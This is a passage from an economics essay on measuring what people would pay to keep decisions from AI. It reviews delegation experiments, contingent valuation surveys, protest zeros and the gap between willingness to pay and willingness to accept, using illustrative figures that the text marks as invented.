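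Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was the worst of the three in the first experiment. In a second experiment, they continued to overpay even after repeated and detailed feedback. They always made the final decision on their own forecasts, so the higher price cannot reflect a difference in autonomy. It shows that people can trust an algorithm too much as well as too little. People who trust it too much will require little payment to hand over decisions, and a researcher who assumes that they judge the algorithm correctly will underestimate how much they value deciding for themselves.

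Hanaki and colleagues also describe an investment experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues (2023), in which clients preferred delegating to algorithms rather than to human experts. However, those willing to delegate would pay similar amounts for either. The researchers asked only these people for an amount, so the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to delegate, including those who most wanted to decide for themselves.

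Two recent surveys are even less informative about the value of deciding. In one of them, *Delegating Consumer Choice to AI*, Majerová, Nadányiová and Pátík (2026) asked 420 young Czechs whether they would pay more for products that an AI recommended. Respondents were more willing to do so for larger purchases and for purchases they approached rationally. The survey concerns the value of a recommendation, and respondents did not have to pay to keep a choice or accept money to give one up.

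In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more and expected it to save them more were more likely to be willing to pay anything for an AI service. People in the survey also valued doing some activities themselves, whatever the outcome. A woman who would pay nothing for an AI to plan her holiday may enjoy planning it, expect the AI to plan a bad one, or both.

### Whether losing a decision to AI matters less

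People delegated more readily to an AI than to another person in both the Berlin and the Karlsruhe experiments, but the evidence does not yet support giving autonomy lost to AI a lower value in a cost-benefit analysis than autonomy lost to a person.

Suppose a woman would pay €20 to keep a decision from a human broker but only €12 to keep it from an AI assistant. She expects to do €5 better than the broker and €3 worse than the assistant. Her d is €15 in both cases, since 20 − 5 = 15 and 12 + 3 = 15. She would pay €8 less in the assistant's case only because she expects it to do better than the broker. The difference would disappear if she learned that the assistant was only as good as the broker. Amounts that combine expected performance with the value of autonomy will also go out of date as AI improves, even if people value deciding for themselves as much as before.

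Delegation rates are a poor guide to the average value people place on keeping a decision. Even if 17% of people would hand a decision to an AI without being paid and only 7% would hand it to a person, the average loss from giving it up could be greater with the AI. The other 83% might pay more to keep the decision from the AI than the other 93% would pay to keep it from a person.

There are still reasons to think the difference may be real. Delegating to a person can cause embarrassment or a feeling of submitting to someone else's will, and delegating to software may avoid both. It may also relieve people of more responsibility. In Karlsruhe, people who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided themselves, and this gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. Surveys in which majorities prefer human deciders seem to contradict this, but Hüholt and Szech point out that people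 can judge AI differently when they have to make the decision themselves.

The type of AI also matters. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research at an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, describes an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that used their earlier choices to predict what they would want, although someone who valued her autonomy might be expected to prefer it. Participants who delegated gave up control in both cases, so loss of control alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps participants doubted that the second algorithm could predict their wishes, or disliked being predicted.

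Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, likewise found little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms in three experiments with 841 people. Participants weighed the control they would keep against the benefits, and did so differently for financial and romantic decisions. A single figure for autonomy lost to AI would hide much of this variation.

### An experiment without the distrust

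The indifference method of Freundt and colleagues could settle much of this if the delegate were an AI. If a participant likes both lotteries equally, the AI's choice between them cannot make her better or worse off, so experimenters don't have to measure or correct her opinion of its competence.

To compare AI with people, the researcher would need to run a version with a human delegate at the same time and with the same kind of participants, and preferably another in which a coin flip decides. The delegates should also be equally predictable, because some participants may pay to avoid uncertainty about what a delegate will do. For example, the researcher could tell participants that the human and the AI had each picked the riskier lottery in half of their earlier decisions, having chosen delegates for which this was true. Any remaining difference in what participants paid would have to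 do with who or what was deciding.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that such an experiment would need at least 240 people in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the 34 points between the human delegate and the coin. The game that Bartling and colleagues used is harder to adapt, because an AI has no earnings for the participant to affect and no dislike of effort.

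No one appears to have published an experiment that uses the indifference method with an AI delegate. If participants paid as much to keep a choice from an AI as from a person, analysts would have no reason to value the loss differently, at least for choices of this kind. If participants paid only what they would pay to avoid a coin toss, analysts would be justified in using a lower value. Neither result would transfer easily to decisions about a mortgage or medical treatment. People may care most about who decides when a wrong decision would hurt them, and in those cases their distrust of the AI is hardest to separate from their wish to decide for themselves.

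## Contingent valuation surveys and the dispute over embedding

Laboratory experiments cannot subject people to a real mortgage refusal, and a rule on lending also matters to people who will never apply for a loan. To find out what a right to a human decision is worth to everyone it affects, economists would have to ask them. A contingent valuation survey describes a change and asks respondents what they would pay for it, or what payment they would accept to go without it. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) counts thousands of such studies in over 130 countries, on subjects from river pollution to baseball stadiums. No one seems to have published one on decision autonomy lost to AI, although a small study could have gone unnoticed.

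### A vote at different prices

Suppose a US state lets lenders decide by software alone and is thinking of changing this. An interviewer might read out the following:

> Lenders in this state may now use software alone to decide on loan applications. The legislature is considering a law that would give every applicant the right to a decision by a trained employee. The employees and the software are equally accurate, equally fast and equally fair to all groups. The law would apply only to loans. To pay for it, every household would owe a one-time extra state tax of $25 and would have that much less to spend on other things. The legislature will see the results of this survey before it decides. Would you vote for or against the law?

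The scenario is the description of the law and what it would change. The tax is the payment vehicle, the way respondents would pay. It has to be compulsory, because people who could contribute voluntarily might say yes to get the law passed and then leave others to pay. The price varies at random, so some respondents hear $25 and others $10, $50 or $100, and each votes only once.

Carson and Groves showed in 2007 that a respondent does best to answer such a question truthfully if she thinks the survey might influence the decision. Economists call a survey that meets this condition consequential. If the law is worth $30 to her, she gains by voting for it at $25 and against it at $50. A researcher could include the sentence about the legislature only if it were true.

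The sentence about mistakes is meant to keep B, the value of expecting a better outcome, at zero, so the interviewer should ask afterwards whether respondents believed it. A real questionnaire would also be much longer. The one Carson and colleagues used after the Exxon Valdez oil spill ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards. Researchers also usually test several drafts on focus groups before they begin the survey.

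Suppose the votes came out as in this table, whose figures are invented.

| Price | Vote for the law | Would pay this price but not the next | Each counted at | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70% | 20% | $10 | $2 |
| $25 | 50% | 20% | $25 | $5 |
| $50 | 30% | 14% | $50 | $7 |
| $100 | 16% | 16% | $100 | $16 |
| Average value | | | | $30 |

Support falls from 70% at $10 to 50% at $25, so about 20% of people would pay at least $10 but less than $25. The Turnbull estimator, a cautious method, counts each of them at $10 and counts the 30% who refuse to pay even $10 at zero. The average comes to $30 per household. More than half of this comes from the 16% who accept the highest price, and the most they would have paid is unknown. If an analyst places people in the middle of each range and assumes that the top group would pay $150 on average, the average from the same votes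 rises to $47.

Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, applied six valuation formulas to a tidy textbook example and got values between $18 and $21. They then applied the formulas to 120 real data sets from 51 studies. On average, one common formula gave values four times as high as another, and the lower one was negative in 18% of the data sets. Support failed to fall in 22% of the steps from one price level to the next. Nearly a quarter of respondents still said yes at or near the highest price. Larger samples reduce these problems, so anyone commissioning a survey on human decisions should budget for several thousand respondents and report results from more than one formula.

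### From the Exxon Valdez to "hopeless"

Contingent valuation became controversial because of a lawsuit over the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989, which never reached trial. Many of the people who cared about the damage had never been to the area and never would. Economists call the value such people place on a location its passive use value, and it can't be inferred from what they buy. Someone who never borrows but dislikes the idea of software judging her neighbours' loan applications is in a similar position.

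Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Hausman, Leonard and McFadden put the direct loss from missed recreation at $4 million. Alaska showed its estimate to Exxon, and the company settled for approximately $3 billion. The settlement and the estimate are not closely comparable, because about $2 billion of the settlement was for response and restoration and only $1 billion was for damage to natural resources.

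Exxon then held a conference on research it had sponsored, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US government asked a panel under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, to assess the method. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) cautiously supported it in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluding that a well-conducted study could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages, including lost passive use value. They recommended in-person interviews and a test of whether respondents would pay more for a larger amount of the good.

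Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, rejected this conclusion. They argued that without a market price to compare the answers with, a survey can be credible only if it is internally consistent, and that contingent valuation had failed such tests. They thought better questionnaires were unlikely to help because people had no preferences about these goods to measure.

Hausman's "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless" (2012) names three lasting problems with these surveys: people overstate what they would pay, their willingness to pay differs greatly from their willingness to accept compensation, and the values they state hardly change with the amount of the good. Hausman believes respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly", and would give such studies no weight in public decisions until researchers solve these problems.

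Haab, Interis, Petrolia and Whitehead replied in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) that the debate was still open and that dismissing the method was unwarranted. Government researchers continued to use it. In a 2017 paper, Bishop and colleagues valued the damage from BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill at $17.2 billion. Estimates based on people's behaviour proved fragile too. Whitehead (2024) recalls in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that Whitehead and three colleagues first put the spill's cost to recreational anglers at $585 million, then published a correction with a best estimate of $78 million.

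Both sides have had paying clients. Exxon sponsored much of the early criticism, and according to Whitehead, BP later funded more of it. Carson has worked on damage assessments for governments, and Whitehead was a consultant to Florida after the BP spill. This funding is a reason to look closely at the tests, and other researchers have been able to reanalyse most of them.

### Birds, lakes and rescue teams

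The embedding effect occurs when people state much the same value for a small amount of a good as for a large one, or for a part as for the whole. The most famous example comes from a survey that Desvousges and co-authors carried out for Exxon in Atlanta shopping malls. They asked what people would pay for a programme to keep birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that it would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

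If these answers are values, a bird is worth 4 cents per household when the programme saves 2,000 birds ($80 divided by 2,000) and about 0.04 cents when it saves 200,000 ($88 divided by 200,000). To explain results like this, Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that a small contribution satisfies them as much as a large one.

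Carson points out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A respondent who cared about the population's survival had little reason to distinguish between these percentages. When Hanemann repeated the survey in 2008 with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, respondents were willing to pay considerably more to prevent the larger loss. But Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, concedes that the original study, despite its faults, is probably evidence of insensitivity to scope.

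A telephone survey by Kahneman and Knetsch is more worrying for anyone who wants to value one right among many. People asked only about better equipment and personnel for rescues said they would pay $123 on average. Another group first valued a broad package of environmental services at $136, then divided that sum among its parts. They gave $29 to disaster preparedness, including $14 for rescue equipment and personnel. The value people put on the same improvement therefore depended on whether they considered it alone or as part of a broader package.

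Carson replies that economic theory predicts a drop. Once a household has paid for several goods, it has less money left and less need for another. Respondents also had little reason to think that "environmental services" included rescue teams. Both points are fair, but an analyst who needs a value for rescue teams still has to choose between two figures that differ by a factor of nine.

A scope test checks for embedding by offering different groups different amounts of the good and comparing what they would pay. Carson found over 30 tests in which people would pay more for a larger amount. In two large in-person surveys, one on pollution off Los Angeles and one on a conservation zone in Australia, respondents valued the larger good almost twice as much as the smaller. These results refute the claim that respondents always ignore the amount.

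Later evidence is more mixed. Whitehead and colleagues could repeat nine scope tests from published data, and with one standard formula, five of the nine showed no statistically significant difference. They warn against judging the method by this result, because small samples can easily hide a real difference.

### When the parts are worth more than the whole

Diamond and Hausman wanted a stricter test. Passing a scope test requires only that people pay more for a larger good, and an extra dollar will do if the sample is big enough. An adding-up test also checks whether the difference is the right size. For two goods, A and B, it requires that

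WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is in place and paid for)

Suppose a household would pay at most $100 for goods A and B together and at most $60 for A alone. If it pays $60 for A, it is exactly as well off as it was at the start. If it then pays $40 for B, it has spent $100 on both goods, which also leaves it as well off as at the start. So after paying $60 for A, the most it should pay for B is $40. A household without A might pay more than $40 for B, because either good could partly substitute for the other.

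Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, applied the test to a survey that other researchers had designed for a pollution case in Oklahoma. They divided a clean-up of a river system and a lake into four steps. One group of respondents valued the whole clean-up at $200 per household. Four other groups valued one step each, at $187, $97, $144 and $181, or about $610 in total.

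The same answers pass a scope test. The original researchers had compared the whole with what became the second step. Their values are $200 and $97, a difference of about four times its standard error. An official who saw only that comparison would have no reason to suspect that the parts added up to three times the whole.

Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, objected that the questionnaire did not properly state that respondents already had the earlier steps and had paid for them, in which case the parts should add up to more than the whole. Whitehead also criticised the data, which came from a fairly cheap online sample of volunteers. Only 172 people valued the whole clean-up, an average of about 29 at each price. Of those asked the highest price, $405, 45% accepted it, and they account for $182 of the $200.

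In *Reply to Whitehead*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020) answered that respondents did know about the earlier steps, and that the effect of having paid for them was too small to matter. They also found the same flaws in data from Whitehead's own surveys, where support sometimes rose with the price in 12 of 15 data sets.

Most of the argument concerns which formula to use. Whitehead reran the test with three others:

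| Formula | Whole | Sum of the four steps | Whitehead's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnbull (cautious) | $200 | $610 | Fails |
| Mean, allowing negative values | $250 | $418 | Passes |
| Mean, positive values only | $434 | $1,114 | Fails |
| Median | $201 | $359 | Passes |

Desvousges and colleagues reject both passes. One pass relies on the assumption that many people would pay to prevent a clean-up. The other wrongly adds up medians, since the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. Whitehead later admitted an error in a further check, but maintains that the data are too imprecise to show a failure. Still, the parts add up to at least two thirds more than the whole in every row. Where the test passes, it passes because the margins of error are wide, so a pass gives little reassurance to someone who wants to use the values.

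Carson's best reply is that people fail adding-up tests with ordinary goods too. Bateman and colleagues ran one with students, using coffee and pizza, and the values did not add up. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, likewise accept that the test follows from standard theory but say it raises practical issues. These are reasons not to reject every survey that fails, but they do not make it safe to add up values from separate surveys, as officials who assess one AI rule after another would be tempted to do.

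### What people say and what they pay

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real. Murphy and colleagues reviewed experiments on this bias and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35, a figure Carson cites. At that ratio, the $30 in the lending example would correspond to a real payment of about $22. But experimenters often tell participants repeatedly that their answers will have no effect. A good contingent valuation survey tells respondents that their answers could have an effect, so Carson doubts that the ratio applies to it.

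People may understate in surveys what they would pay. Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values estimated from behaviour, such as how far people travelled to fish or how much more they paid for houses in pleasant places. The survey values were 11% lower on average than those based on behaviour. Surveys worded like an actual ballot question have also come close to the result of the vote. These checks cover goods that people use or vote on. To check the lending survey in the same way, researchers would need a state that held a referendum on having people decide loan applications, or lenders that charged for it.

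How people would pay matters more than whether the payment is hypothetical. Suppose a bank asks its customers whether they would pay $25 to have a loan officer decide their applications. A customer who might want this one day should say yes, whatever it is worth to her, because a yes makes the bank more likely to offer the service and she can still decline it. Carson makes the same point about market research on new products. The bank's survey would therefore exaggerate the value of human decisions, and a vote on a compulsory tax would avoid this source of exaggeration.

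An experiment on writing shows that a general preference for humans over AI can have little effect when people have to pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by the language model GPT-4. Half learned that an AI had written it, and the other half believed it was by Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. The story broke off at a tense point, and participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to do so. As in the share-price experiment by Hanaki and colleagues, a randomly drawn price gave them a reason to name their true limit.

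Those who thought an AI had written the story rated it lower, especially for authenticity. But the two groups' offers for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and neither difference was statistically significant. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for a human's writing. Among them, those who had read the "AI" story rated it much lower than those who had read the "human" one, but offered about as much money and time.

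The study offers limited evidence about autonomy, because participants gave up no decision and many may simply have wanted to know how the story ended. Among those who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% mentioned writers' livelihoods, but giving up part of a bonus would not obviously have helped any writer. The group also had only about 240 members, split between the two labels, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Abel and Johnson did not run a consequential survey, and they asked people whether they would have paid more without naming a price. Pollsters ask much the same kind of question when they find majorities who say they want humans to make important decisions, and nobody should convert those results into money.

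### A right in lending, a right in hiring

The draft question could be part of an adding-up test. One group of respondents would vote on the lending law. Another would learn that the legislature had already passed that law, with its tax, and would vote on a similar law for hiring. The last group would vote on both laws together, for a single tax. Suppose these are the averages:

| What respondents vote on | Average value per household |
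|---|---|
| Lending | $30 |
| Hiring, once lending is secured | $28 |
| Lending and hiring together | $34 |

The survey passes a scope test, since people would pay $34 for both rights and $30 for the right in lending alone. But the two rights valued separately add up to $58, which is $24 more than people would pay for both together. The right in hiring is worth $28 according to the people who voted on it, but only $4 if the analyst subtracts the value of the right in lending from the value of both.

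Neither of the usual explanations works. A $30 tax would hardly change what a household can afford. If one right makes the other less necessary, the $28 from people who voted on hiring should already reflect this, because they knew that lending was secured. Perhaps each group was really voting on whether people or machines should be in charge, which seemed to be worth about $30 to them. But a voter who wanted the state to take a stand, and reasonably thought one law was enough, should pay very little for the hiring law, because the state had already taken its stand on lending.

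An adding-up test like this needs far fewer respondents than a scope test. If answers vary as much as in the earlier table, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the $24 gap. A scope test would need over 2,000 in each group to have the same chance of showing that $34 is more than $30. Researchers who can recruit enough people for a convincing scope test can therefore run an adding-up test as well.

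In a state with four million households, the two laws would be worth $232 million if an analyst added their separate values and $136 million if she valued them as a package. Carson advises offering respondents the complete bundle when that is what the government is considering, which would make $136 million the right figure. This works if one legislature passes both laws at once. In practice, one agency may write the rule for lenders and another the rule for employers two years later. If each agency commissioned its own survey and found a value of about $30 per household, neither would notice that households had offered much the same $30 twice.

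### A good without a unit

Researchers can count acres and birds, but they still have trouble getting survey respondents to give values that vary with the number. Autonomy has no obvious unit to count. A law could protect more of it by covering more kinds of decision, more people or more important decisions, or by giving a person the final say instead of a chance to object. Nobody has a rule for converting one of these improvements into another.

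Carson describes several ways in which respondents can value something other than what the researcher intended, and a survey about a right to a human decision is open to all of them. Respondents may think of a larger good, such as human control of AI in general, or treat the lending law as a symbol of it. They may measure the good by whether machines can overrule people at all, while the researcher measures it by the number of areas of life that a law covers. They may also doubt that they would get what the survey describes. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends makes the decision in name only, and a respondent who expects this will pay little for any number of such officers.

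Carson also names two kinds of good for which responses tend to be insensitive to scope even in careful surveys. One is a small change in a low probability. Few households apply for a loan in any month, and fewer still would insist on a human decision, so much of what households would buy is protection against something unlikely. The other is a programme that delivers several things at once, such as the protection of several endangered species, and whose parts people find hard to value separately. A general right to human decisions in lending, hiring, housing and insurance is such a programme.

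Researchers could make the good more concrete by stating how many people it covers. One version of the lending survey might give the right to a human decision to the 10,000 applicants a year who seek loans above $50,000, and another might give it to all 100,000 applicants. Respondents could then see how much more they were getting. This would help if they thought of human decisions as a service, since a service for ten times as many people should normally be worth more.

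But a respondent may think of a human decision as a right that the state should recognise however many people use it. She might then sincerely be willing to pay $30 for either version. Equal values for 2,000 and 200,000 birds suggest that something has gone wrong, but equal values for a right may be either a mistake or an accurate report of what she cares about, and a scope test can't distinguish the two. Carson's favourable verdict on contingent valuation covers "well-defined public goods", so a survey on autonomy would first have to define autonomy as such a good.

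## Zero answers, refusals and the gap between paying and being paid

In the invented lending survey, 30% of respondents would not pay even $10 for a right to a human decision, and the cautious formula counted all of them at zero. Some may not care who decides on loans, while others may care but have no money to spare, or think nobody should have to pay for a right. Economists call a zero given for this last reason a protest zero, because the person is rejecting the question or the payment and may still value the good.

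### What people mean by zero

To tell these people apart, researchers ask those who refuse to pay why they refuse. *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) reviewed 38 surveys and found no standard rule for sorting the answers, though researchers agree on how to sort some of them. The table applies researchers' usual practice to invented answers about the lending law.

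| Reason for not paying | Usual treatment | What the right may be worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't care who decides." | True zero | Nothing |
| "I can't afford it." | True zero in most studies | Something, but less than what she would have to go without |
| "The government would waste the money." | Protest | Unknown |
| "The banks should pay." | Protest | Unknown |
| "I should not have to pay for a right." | Protest | Unknown, possibly a lot |
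| "The loan officer would just do what the computer says." | Disputed | Nothing under this law, perhaps more under a stricter one |

Willingness to pay (WTP) by definition depends on income, so "I can't afford it" counts as a true zero. But a woman with no money to spare may have a WTP of zero for a right she would not give up for $500.

If the survey takes the form of a vote, a protester votes no at any price and looks like someone who values the right at less than the price. The interviewer therefore has to ask everyone who votes no why they did.

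Even then, the survey will miss people who object to paying but name a sum anyway. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany, most of them contacted through a university mailing list, how much extra they would pay for eggs and meat from better-treated animals. Participants could give reasons for their answer even if they named a positive sum. Frey and Pirscher counted someone as protesting if they said, for example, that the government should deal with the problem or that money cannot settle a moral question. By this standard 32.3% of participants protested, but only 8.7% both protested and answered zero.

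Only about 1% of the answers said that people can expect animal welfare and should not have to pay for it. This is the closest answer to "I should not have to pay for a right", but the participants were not being asked to pay for a right of their own, so the objection could be much more common in a survey about human decisions.

### How often people protest

Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, compared 254 samples from 157 studies. The average share of protest responses was about 18%, and the highest was 59%. These rates depend partly on researchers' rules for what counts as a protest, and Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies did not report those rules adequately. *Influence of prior knowledge and experience on willingness to pay*, a survey on hospice care, counted as protesters only people who said that the government should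 pay or that patients should pay for themselves, and found a protest rate of 6.5%.

Many people can support something and still refuse, in protest, to pay for it. In *Willingness to pay for measures to increase use of active school transport*, 94% of respondents supported the measures, but 54% refused to contribute. The researchers classified 343 of the 600 refusals as protests. If they had counted these as zeros, they would have concluded that the measures had no value to hundreds of people who supported them.

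### Three averages from the same answers

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people what they would pay for the lending law. Of these, 600 name sums that average $50, while 250 give true zeros and 150 protest. The average value depends on how the analyst treats the protests.

| Treatment of the 150 protests | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 600 × $50 ÷ 1,000 | $30 |
| Drop them | 600 × $50 ÷ 850 | About $35 |
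| Assume they value the law as the payers do | 750 × $50 ÷ 1,000 | $37.50 |

If the law costs $33 per household, it fails the cost-benefit test when protests count as zero and passes otherwise.

The most common way to treat protest answers is to drop them. Rankin and Robinson quote the economist Freeman, who held that analysts must drop people who bid zero because they believe they have an inherent right to the good. His reason was that such a bid does not show what the good is worth to the bidder, and he is right. But an analyst who then multiplies the $35 by the number of households in the state assumes that protesters also value the law at $35, and she has no evidence for that. In a survey on autonomy, dropping protesters would also exclude the people who feel most strongly that the decision is theirs by right.

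Researchers have tried to do better with statistical models. A selection model estimates how likely different kinds of people are to protest and adjusts the average accordingly. Multiple imputation fills in several plausible values for each protester, based on the answers of similar respondents. A double-hurdle model separates a person's decision to take part in the valuation from the sum she names. Rankin and Robinson report that it was judged the most suitable in a review of health studies.

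These models can correct for differences that the survey recorded, such as age and income. They are less helpful if the belief that the right is already theirs leads people both to protest and to value it highly. A selection model can allow for this, but the result depends on assumptions that nobody can check, because the protesters named no sum. An analyst also can't borrow a correction from another survey, because protesters differ between surveys. In the German study, those who protested with a zero were younger than other participants and more often women, while several studies in Rankin and Robinson's review found that older people and men protested more.

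An analyst can also work out how much the protesters would have to value the law to change the verdict. At a cost of $33 per household, the 1,000 people would have to value it at $33,000 in total. The payers account for $30,000, so the protesters would have to account for the other $3,000, or $20 each. Officials can then judge whether $20 is plausible for people who think they should not have to pay.

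Unusually high bids can affect an average more than protest zeros do. Frey and Pirscher found that people would pay an average of €2.89 extra for a kilo of pork if the pigs had more space. Leaving out people who bid zero in protest raised this to €3.09, but leaving out unusually high bids lowered it to €2.10.

### What a zero for AI help can mean

Zeros are even harder to interpret when researchers don't ask about them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, from April to July 2026. Each person saw nine of 45 tasks, such as booking travel and managing a budget, and typed in what they would pay for an automated version, both once and as a monthly subscription. Of the 2,429 usable one-time answers, 700 were zero. The median was $10 and the highest was $200,000, which alone would add $82 to the mean.

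The researchers first modelled whether a person would pay anything, then how much those willing to pay would pay. Expected savings were linked to both. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of paying something by 45%, but trust had no clear effect on the amount. A model that treated zero as just another low price would not have shown this difference.

At most about 416 of the 700 zeros came from people who wanted to keep the whole task for themselves, because only 16% of all answers said that the AI should do none of it. The other zeros, at least 280, came from people who wanted the AI to do some of the work but would not pay for it. They may have expected to get the help free, as many people already do.

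A zero answer also doesn't show how much someone values keeping a task. Suppose two women would each save $10 worth of effort by having an AI do their budgets. One doesn't mind who does hers but expects the AI to make mistakes that would cost her $10, so the service is worth nothing to her. The other trusts the AI but values doing her budget herself at $25 for its own sake, so she would need a payment of $15 to hand it over. Both answer zero, because the survey asked only what they would pay and the analysis excluded negative amounts.

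Zeros were most common for mental health and emotional support, at 43.9%. People also trusted AI least with these tasks, so it is unclear whether they wanted to keep them or expected AI to do them badly. The researchers asked people who wanted little or no automation why, and the reasons included enjoying the task and finding it too personal, but the paper does not report how many chose each one. To measure what keeping a task is worth, a survey would have to let people state either what they would pay to hand it over or what they would have to be paid to do so.

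### Why people ask for more than they would pay

People often want more to give something up than they would pay to get it, like the woman who would pay €25 for a loan officer's decision but wants €60 to give one up. OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites Horowitz and McConnell's review of 45 studies, in which willingness to accept (WTA) was on average 7.2 times willingness to pay (WTP). The ratio was 2.1 for lotteries, 2.9 for private goods and 10.4 for public and other non-market goods. The ratio was no lower in studies that used real goods, so hypothetical questions alone don't explain the gap.

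Income explains some large gaps but should hardly affect this one. If the woman has €2,000 a month, paying €25 or receiving €60 barely changes what she can afford, so a euro is worth about the same to her either way.

A lack of substitutes can matter much more. If another bank offers the same loan with a loan officer for €10 extra, she can replace what she lost and has little reason to demand €60. If every lender has switched to software, she can't buy a replacement, and it may take a large sum to make up for the loss. The compensation people want for losing human decisions could therefore rise as AI spreads, even if their tastes stay the same.

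The usual explanation for the gap is loss aversion, which means that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Experience may reduce it. The OECD cites a study by List in which experienced traders showed no loss aversion, but hardly anyone has experience of selling a right to a human decision.

The gap also affects comparisons between the experiments on autonomy. Freundt and colleagues mainly measured what people would pay to keep a choice, while Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf measured the payment people wanted for giving one up. A higher figure from the second method would not show that people care more about keeping decisions from algorithms.

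### Selling and protecting personal data

No one seems to have measured the gap for a decision lost to AI. The closest good economists have studied is privacy, which people also have by default, rarely trade and often describe as a right.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) ran a field experiment with shoppers at a mall near Pittsburgh. Some received an untracked $10 gift card. Others received a $12 card and learned that the researchers would track what they bought with it. Everyone could then swap for the other card, so they all had the same choice between privacy and $2. The starting card should not have mattered to someone who knew what privacy was worth to her. But the shoppers valued privacy much more when they were offered money to give it up than when they had to pay to get it. The gap was large compared with those in similar studies of consumer goods.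 Income can't explain it, since only $2 of a free gift was at stake.

Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 a month to allow access to it. Winegar and Sunstein call this 16-to-1 ratio a "superendowment effect" and contrast it with the 2-to-1 ratio researchers often find.

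Protest answers may account for some of the $80. People who object to selling something can name an outrageous price, just as people who object to buying it can answer zero. But protest is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if 30% of respondents had protested, more than a quarter of the others would still have asked for at least $80.

People do not always exaggerate what they would accept. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people whether they would stop using Facebook for a week for various sums. The median price was $4.94 when the question was hypothetical and $15.61 when Lee might hold them to their answer. Part of the difference arose because people disliked the monitoring involved in the real version.

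These results do not provide a multiplier for autonomy. People may want privacy for its own sake or because they fear what a firm will do with their data, and *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* argues that researchers need to measure these two motives separately. A ratio of 16 to 1 for both together need not hold for either alone. But the privacy studies suggest that the choice between WTP and WTA could matter far more than the treatment of protests, which changed the average in the lending example by only a quarter.

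### Which measure fits a lost decision

As with the borrowers in Lyon and Madrid, WTA fits the loss of a decision or right that a person already has, and WTP usually fits the gain of a new one. The OECD chapter also treats WTA as the appropriate measure when people give up something they are entitled to.

The panel led by Arrow and Solow nevertheless favoured WTP, because income limits it and people are less likely to overstate it. That is a good reason to trust WTP figures more, but it doesn't make WTP the right measure of a loss. Suppose that abolishing human review would save €40 per borrower. The change looks worthwhile at a WTP of €25 but not at a WTA of €60, because the savings could not compensate the borrowers. An analyst who uses the €25 because it is more reliable treats the borrowers as if they never had a right to human review.

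She can report both figures and say when the choice between them matters. Abolition would fail on either measure if it saved €20 per borrower and pass on either if it saved €70. The answer depends on who holds the right only if the saving is between €25 and €60.

WTA questions can work when people know what they stand to lose and have a reason not to inflate their price. In a survey described by the OECD, Mourato and Smith asked 214 farmers in the Peruvian Amazon what yearly payment they would need to switch a hectare from slash-and-burn farming to a method that preserves trees. They reminded the farmers that other suppliers were competing for the money. The average answer was $138, close to the $144 a year that the switch would cost them at first. A lender could similarly ask borrowers to bid the discount they would need to let software decide, and accept only the lowest bids. But borrowers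 have no accounts they can use to calculate the value of their autonomy, and their bids would not cover what other people care about.

### When people name no sum

Some borrowers may say that no payment would be enough. They lose no money by saying this in a survey, so the answer does not show whether they would turn down a real offer.

When borrowers refuse money for giving up a right, the interviewer should first find out what they are refusing. Some may find it insulting to take cash for a right but might accept a lower interest rate or an equally good right in its place. Others may distrust the bank. Only those who reject any exchange are refusing to trade the right itself.

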